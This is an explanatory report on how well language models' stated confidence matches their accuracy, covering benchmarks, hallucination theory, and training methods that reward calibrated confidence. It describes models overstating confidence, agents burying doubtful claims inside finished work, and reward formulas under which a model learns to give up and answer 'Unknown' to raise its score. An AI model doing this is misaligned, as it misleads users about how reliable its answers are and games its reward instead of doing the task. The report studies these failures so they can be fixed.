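Suppose a woman has reached 90, and her chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92, if she reaches each age, are 16%, 18% and 20% (invented but plausible figures). A model guesses that she will die at 91, give or take a year. The probability that she dies at 90 is 0.16, at 91 is 0.84 × 0.18 = 0.151, and at 92 is 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.138, for a total of about 45%. A model that stated 70% confidence in this guess would be overconfident by 25 points. We can calculate this from a single question, without knowing when she dies.

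The life tables also give an exact measure of difficulty, since they can be used to calculate how likely the best possible guess is to be right. It is easy to guess the age at which an 80-year-old man will die to within 20 years, but nearly hopeless to guess a man's age at death to within one year knowing nothing else about him. The models adjusted their confidence for difficulty, but not enough. When they had to be within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. When they had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and their true chance was 92.0%.

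The models differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues call the other six chat models. The table shows three of each, and its last column gives how many points overconfidence rose for each extra point of difficulty.

| Model | True chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
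|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

All six models guessed about equally well, and not far below the 56.8% that perfect guesses would have achieved. They differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Because the guesses were so close to the best possible, accuracy fell by about one point for each extra point of difficulty. A figure near 0 in the last column therefore means that a model's confidence fell in step with its accuracy, and a figure of 1 means that its confidence did not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident of hitting a three-year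 window as a 41-year one. Its confidence was nearly constant, like that of the imaginary model that always says 70%, and was also far too high.

The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Across questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, much as people do, while reasoning models did so in 61.1%.

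Michael and colleagues suggest that thinking longer may improve a model's calibration, much as people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. But the chat group included some older and smaller models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. LifeEval also suits models that can calculate. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, and even a model that reproduces them only roughly can produce a decent probability, but it has no similar table for estimating whether it has recalled a court deadline correctly.

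Michael and colleagues had also planned to compare stated confidence with the probabilities that models assigned to their answer tokens. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, the token probabilities tended to be higher, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models wrote out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is a very likely next token whether or not the reasoning was good.

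### Newer models on trivia questions

All eleven of these models were at least a generation old by late 2026. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, on 100 trivia questions. It measured confidence in three ways. The model stated its confidence as a number along with its answer, judged in a separate request how likely that answer was to be true, and answered the question three more times so that the researchers could count how often its answers agreed. The researchers excluded one question, on the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed.

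| Measure of confidence | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Stated in a second request | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, and it was also well calibrated. DeepSeek Flash got about 91% of the questions right and Sonnet 5 about 92%. That left only nine and eight wrong answers, so a few more errors could change these results a lot. Still, an AUROC above 0.9 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

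Agreement between repeated answers did much worse. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors, and two of Sonnet 5's eight, were the same in all three repeats. This differs from what Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found in small Qwen models, where agreement had a better Brier score than stated confidence. The difference may be because small models often guess, and guesses vary between attempts, whereas a stronger model's remaining errors are more often false things it has learned. Either way, a tenant who asks the same chatbot about the deadline four times and gets the same date each time has learned less than it seems, because the answers aren't independent, somewhat like those of Goldman's guru and three followers.

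The models' confidence also depended on how they were asked for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two other ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtract that from 100%. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If someone had checked every answer with confidence below 80%, rephrasing the request alone would have moved between 4% and 9% of answers across that threshold, depending on the model and the wording.

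An unexpected amount of the apparent overconfidence came from scoring errors. The automatic scoring marked "Hazell" wrong because the expected answer was "James Hazell", and the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. Before Meyer and colleagues corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, the two models' measured accuracy was 86% and 88%. Marking a confident right answer as wrong makes a model appear overconfident, so the same problem could inflate the overconfidence reported in other studies. However, Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that matched an error in the key would still have counted as right.

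### When a model may decline to answer

These trivia questions were easy for the models, which had to answer all of them. A chatbot can also say that it doesn't know, as a sensible adviser does when a question is hard enough. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test around this choice for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The total, scaled to run from −100 to 100, is the model's net score.

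Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a model can only gain by guessing. If a right answer instead earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model with a chance p of being right gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average by answering. This is positive only when p is above 50%, so a model that knew its own chance of being right would answer whenever that chance was above 50%. Many purposes require a higher threshold. The tenant with a $500 deposit at stake, for example, needed a 99% chance that the answer was right before it made sense to skip the check.

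Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, and its name is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are false. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right:

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it lacks the right one. A model that never declined a question would have a rate of 100% even if it answered nearly all of them correctly, while one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

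In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision without the questions that had become too easy, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have got 22% wrong and either declined or got partly right the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, was therefore 22/32, or about 69%. But when its answer was clearly right or wrong, it was right 68 times out of 90, or about 76% of the time.

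Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, then a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 59%. It answered about 5% of the questions incorrectly and declined or partly answered about 37%.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
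| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |

A person who asks Carbon a hard question is less likely to get the right answer, but can put more faith in any answer it gives. Carbon must have been able to predict reasonably well which questions it would get wrong. If it had declined at random, it could also have answered about 93% of the declined questions correctly, and so could have answered far more questions correctly than any other model on the list.

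Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right answer does good, and that no answer does neither. Fable 5.1 is then worth 68 − 22w and Carbon 59 − 5w, so Carbon comes out ahead once w is greater than 9/17, or just over a half. Someone who can check every answer in a few seconds may well prefer Fable 5.1, because it comes up with nine more right answers in every hundred. The tenant, for whom a wrong date is a disaster, should prefer Carbon but would still have to check, since 93% is below 99%. (The questions are meant to be difficult, and a chatbot that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory, so either model might do better on an ordinary deadline.)

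### Knowing more and guessing less

The most accurate model did not have the lowest hallucination rate in any of the rankings cited here. When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* test (2025), xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. In a ranking after that, Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%, and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. On the revised test, Fable 5.1 still led on accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

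The hallucination rate alone can mislead, as MiniCPM5-1B shows, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. It is harder for a model to decline only the questions it would get wrong.

Google's models seem to have improved at this within about a year. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. By the same arithmetic as before, it gave wrong answers to about 41 questions in every hundred and declined or partly answered only about 6. Carbon gave about six more right answers per hundred than Gemini 3 Pro and about 36 fewer wrong ones, mostly because it declined to answer more often. The benchmark was revised in the meantime, but the revision removed easy questions and lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

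Anthropic's models moved the other way over the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored higher overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but answered more often when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was similar. On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. That works out to 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score stayed the same. A user who was used to how often Fable 5 was wrong would have had to adjust after the update.

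A model's overall rate is only a rough guide to how it handles tenancy law, because performance varies by subject. When the test launched in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A model's figure can also include answers from another model. When safety filters flag a question to Fable 5, an older Claude model answers instead, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the test's questions.

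There is little sign that developers have raised their models' scores by training on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, and the models' rankings on the two sets were almost identical.

The test records whether a model answered but not how sure it sounded, which users also see. A wrong answer full of warnings loses the same point as one stated with certainty. Finding out whether Fable 5.1 hedged more in its 22 wrong answers than in its 68 right ones would require asking for its confidence as well, as Meyer and colleagues did with Sonnet 5.

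### Long texts, advice and work by agents

Almost all of this evidence concerns short questions with one right answer, but people often ask a chatbot for an essay, a plan or an opinion. A long reply contains many claims, so a single confidence figure for the whole reply is hard to interpret. If a reply makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A model could accurately report either figure, depending on whether it means each claim or the whole reply.

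Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each one. Sonnet 5, which did not see the confidence figures, compared the claims with Wikipedia and found that the articles supported 83, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. Five errors are too few to say much about long texts in general. But the nine-point gap is small, and a reader who saw "83%" beside a date of birth might well leave it unchecked.

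Sonnet 5, which marked the claims, at first labelled 20 of them as contradicted, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that 15 of the labels were wrong. Using one model to measure another's calibration in long texts is cheaper than checking by hand, but the judge can be wrong too.

Advice is even harder to grade, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. If the tenant asks whether suing over 500 dollars is worth it, the answer depends on how the tenant feels about spending a morning in court. Meyer and colleagues say their study doesn't cover subjective advice or claims whose truth changes over time. Legal deadlines are in the second group, so a model could be well calibrated about the law as it stood in its training data but confidently wrong about a rule that has since changed.

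AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, can also hide a doubtful claim from the user. An agent that misremembers a deadline in step two may draft a letter, fill in a form and set a reminder using the wrong date, and the user then sees the finished job rather than the doubtful claim. Developers measure part of this problem. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports the company's lowest rate of fabrication yet in internal tests on Antigravity, its platform for agents, but gives no figure to compare with other models.

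An agent also has to judge when its work is good enough. If it rated its draft of the tenant's letter above a better one by a lawyer, it would have little reason to revise the draft or warn the tenant that the letter needed review. A test of short factual answers can't reveal this mistake, because the model doesn't have to compare its work with anyone else's.

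## Why do models sound surer than they should, and can training fix it?

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Later training, called post-training, can make them less accurate. Even when a probability inside the model is good, the model's wording may not express enough doubt.

### Predicting text rewards accurate probabilities

During pre-training, the model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after a certain phrase about rental deposits, the training text continues with "30 days" 70% of the time and "21 days" the other 30%. A model that gives "30 days" a probability of q, and "21 days" the rest, has an average loss of

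$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

If an answer is correct 70% of the time and a model gives it probability q, the model's average log loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.76 when q is 0.9. The loss is lowest when the probability equals the frequency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them all down would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement.

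Pre-training teaches a model to match how often claims appear in text, however. If 70% of web pages repeat a deadline that changed last year, pre-training rewards the model for giving the old deadline a probability of 70%.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues described a way to measure a model's confidence in its own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model answers a question and is then asked whether that answer is true or false. The probability it gives the token "true" serves as its confidence. Steyvers and Peters cite the paper as evidence that models can distinguish problems they can solve from problems they can't. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included calibration plots for multiple-choice questions from before and after reinforcement learning, which is training that makes high-reward answers more likely. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots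 to show that the pre-trained model was well calibrated and that calibration can suffer afterwards.

Later work found that a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even before post-training. The GPT-4 plots measure something different, the probabilities of the letters A to D. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small pre-trained model, to answer questions and state its confidence. It got 40% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53, which suggests that its stated confidence averaged over 90%. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the number in a sentence like "I am 90% sure", but it doesn't tie that number to how often the model itself is right.

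### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model with this kind of calibration must sometimes hallucinate, even if its training text contains no false statements.

Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are which. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem says that

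$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting test ("is it valid?"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, roughly measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training distribution.

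When a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a calibrated model that has to name a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as an error. It missorts only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its sorting error is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model must then be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%, and it is in fact wrong 364 times out of 365. Models make far fewer spelling errors because spelling follows patterns that make valid and invalid words easy to tell apart.

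The share of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that isn't there. If 20% of the birthday statements concern people who appear only once, a method devised by Alan Turing gives about a 20% chance that the next statement will concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many people are missing from the training text.

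The exact theorem gives a bound that is lower than this rule of thumb by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The difference is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. In the tenant's case, the deadline in a large state probably appears on hundreds of web pages, while a small town's special rule may appear on one or none.

Hallucination isn't inevitable, though. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else will never hallucinate. It is badly calibrated by the measure δ, because its replies don't match the frequencies in ordinary text. But a model can do badly on δ yet state its confidence accurately. It can say "I don't know" far more often than people do online and still be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

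The theory also depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but assumes the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains many errors, so models may do worse than the theorem predicts. Some mistakes also have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found one.

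### Guessing never loses points

After pre-training, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark every answer as either right or wrong and give no credit for declining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

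OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |

o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

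Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. One that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) To match the tenant's threshold of 99%, an examiner would have to deduct 99 points for each wrong deadline.

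No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore suggest stating the scoring rule in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

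They also show that a change that reduces a model's errors can lower its accuracy score. They had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and decline if they judged their two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, so the grading argument depends on developers choosing data, methods and models by these scores. That is plausible, but the argument concerns incentives and doesn't measure how much overconfidence they cause. The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis, for example, deducts a point for each wrong answer in its net score.

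### How post-training can hide doubt

Many chatbots are trained on human preferences: people compare replies, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning steers the chatbot towards replies the reward model scores highly. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this training is one reason models rarely express doubt, since people often prefer confident replies even when they are no more accurate. Raters who can't check an answer are in much the same position as the participants in Sah, Moore and MacCoun's study who never learned how accurate their adviser was. Those participants followed confident advisers much more than hesitant ones.

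Standard reward models also favour replies with high stated confidence, according to a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues cited in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). Leng and colleagues designed two training methods to correct this. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried both on trivia questions, the expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.35 for their untreated model, so removing the bias may not be enough by itself.

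Reasoning models often learn from a simpler reward that needs no human rater, with one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had often removed one or both of the two needed to answer it. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When they then asked the model for its confidence, its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as its error rate, so it seems to have said about 100% every time. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy barely changed, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

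This reward gives a right answer one point whatever confidence the model states, so it neither favours overconfidence directly nor corrects overconfidence that is already there. Not all reasoning models end up like this one. The five that Michael and colleagues tested on life expectancy were much better calibrated than the chat models, so reinforcement learning doesn't harm calibration in every form.

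A model whose answers always express certainty may still contain useful information about its errors. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared several confidence measures for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probe | 0.02 | 0.82 |
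| Stated number after calibration training | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The researchers trained the probe, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did, so much of the information was present in the model but missing from its text. Steyvers and Peters report that studies have consistently found that token probabilities track accuracy more closely than stated confidence does. Newer models may be narrowing the gap, since stated confidence was a better guide to accuracy than agreement between answers when Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash.

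### Rewarding honest confidence

The last row of the table comes from training with a scoring rule, which is a formula that rewards a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the true probability. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model answers a question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and a program checks the answer. With the confidence rescaled to a number q between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\ln q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

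If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). For p = 0.7, this is the loss from the "30 days" example with the sign reversed, so it is highest when the model states 70%. Here the 70% is how often the model is right, whereas in pre-training it was how often a phrase appeared in the text.

The researchers rewarded only the model's stated confidence and left its answers unchanged, so accuracy stayed at 63%. Each training run took seven days on one graphics processor. After that, stating the confidence adds only a few tokens to each answer.

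Damani and colleagues trained answers and confidence together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the answer's Brier score. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Whatever the answer, the model earns the most on average by stating q = p, which makes the last term zero. Its average reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%.

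On the questions with missing paragraphs, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was 62% instead of 63%. Replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained only to be correct, because the RLCR model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its replies averaged 113 tokens and its ECE was 0.09, so most of the improvement remained.

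### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The RLCR reward needs its first term, the point for being right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is zero both when it is sure to be right and when it is sure to be wrong. Being right every time is hard, but any model can give a useless answer and state 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero, as it did with the logarithmic reward alone. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem because its model can't change its answers to suit the reward.

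Rewarding right answers helps only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty. Under some formulas, the model still earns more by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below a certain level. The table shows how the small Qwen model did on questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
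| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Under the last two rewards, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where giving up could raise the model's reward the most. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That might suit the tenant, who has little use for a 40% chance of the right deadline, but someone who could easily check the answer would rather have the guess with an accurate confidence of 40%. The effect also varied a lot between tasks. On one set of mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, while on another the double Brier penalty barely reduced it.

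Tan and colleagues also prove that rewards like RLCR's are closely related to the exam with penalties. Suppose a model takes that exam at every threshold t from 0 to 1, answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t, and receives a total in which each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t). Its totals for a right and a wrong answer are

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

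and these are exactly the RLCR rewards.

RLCR has a weakness for people with a lot at stake, because only 1% of its total weight is on thresholds above 90%. A model that states 99% when it is right 90% of the time, the error that cost our hundred tenants 5,000 dollars, loses an average of only 0.008 points. One of the alternatives that Tan and colleagues tested gives every threshold equal weight, so a model loses 0.14 points for the same overstatement, about 17 times as much. However, on one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with this alternative got 33% of the easy questions right, compared with 53% for the model trained only on correctness.

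Researchers are still building on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, combines the same correctness and Brier terms to train reasoning models.

### Repairs that leave the model as it is

Someone who can't retrain a model can still ask it the same question several times and use how often the answers agree as a measure of confidence. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.11. Each extra answer takes more compute, though, and the method misses errors that the model makes every time. Combining agreement with the model's stated confidence may or may not help. Meyer and colleagues averaged the two, and AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash but fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet 5, with too few errors to rule out chance in either case. Damani and colleagues had more success when they took a vote among their RLCR model's answers and weighted each vote by its stated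 confidence, which gave better accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

These methods produce a number, but most replies express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I believe". Linguistic calibration is the attempt to make such wording match the chance of being right. But readers differ in how likely they think something is when they read "probably". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a sentence's confidence as a spread of probabilities that different readers might assign to it.

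Their system first estimates this spread for a reply and then corrects its average μ, using answers already marked right or wrong, with the formula

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr)$$

The logit of μ is the logarithm of the odds μ/(1 − μ), σ turns log odds back into a probability, and w and b are numbers fitted to the marked answers. If w is 0.5 and b is 0, the odds for a reply that sounds 90% sure fall from 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. The system then looks up hedging phrases that suggest about 75%, and another language model rewrites the reply with them.

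On three sets of questions and five families of models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kind of questions used for the correction. But language models judged how confident the rewritten replies sounded, and human readers might judge them differently. The correction also keeps replies in the same order of confidence as long as w is positive. It can tone down a model that always sounds too sure, but if the model sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the rewritten replies will also sound equally sure of both.

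### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

A developer can't train a chatbot on every question people will ask, so the benefits of calibration training have to carry over to new subjects. The table shows how well they carried over. It compares *Rewarding Doubt* with the original Llama 3 8B, and RLCR with the same Qwen model trained only to be correct.

| Method and training questions | Test questions | ECE of comparison model | ECE after calibration training |
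|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt*, trivia | Trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| | Medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| | Common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| RLCR, missing paragraphs | Same kind | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Five other sets | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration usually improved on unfamiliar questions, but it always remained worse than on familiar ones. On the common-sense questions, calibration didn't improve, but the stated confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64). The probe did worse on these questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48.

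Damani and colleagues also tested their RLCR model by having it answer the same question repeatedly. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in all the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The total was close to that on familiar questions but often higher on unfamiliar ones, because the model was too sure of answers that contradicted each other.

Before the reinforcement learning in mathematics, they also tried briefly training the model on worked examples of uncertainty analysis. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 51% to 44%, perhaps because the model lost some of its earlier learning.

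All these reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and larger models might carry the skill over better. In the studies Steyvers and Peters review, training carried over in part to new subjects and question formats, but not between different ways of judging confidence. A model trained to give a numerical confidence rating for a single answer was no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

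## How confident do people assume a model is?

Better stated confidence only helps a reader who gets to see it, and many replies contain no number and no hedge. The tenant's chatbot gave a statute and a date and left it at that. A neighbour who answered as briefly might still have given something away through a pause or a tone of voice. With a chatbot, readers have to supply their own estimate, based on what they already believe about computers, how fast the answer came or how it looks on the page. (Steyvers and colleagues, for example, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make them more accurate.)

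### The same choices from a person and a robot

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on how confident people think humans and artificial agents are. In the first, participants saw two squares of visual noise and had to pick the one containing a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each agent had been after each choice, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times from the same real person's record, so on average the agents differed only in how the researchers described and drew them.

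Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They rated confidence at 55 when the choice was right and 45 when it was wrong, so calling the agent a robot raised its apparent confidence almost as much as being right did.

Five of the seven experiments compared ratings of a machine and a person.

| Experiment (participants) | What the agents did | Machine | Person |
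|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (113) | Found the pattern, with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 (109) | Found the pattern, with fast, steady timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 (56) | As in 2, but a "computer algorithm" replaced the robot | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 (59) | Chose the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 (60) | Named the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The gap was 8 to 12 points for the visual task and 4 points for general knowledge, the task closest to what people ask chatbots. There was no significant difference overall for emotions. In experiments 1 to 5, participants also rated the machine as more trustworthy (by 0.33 to 0.69 standard deviations) and more competent (by 0.50 to 0.83).

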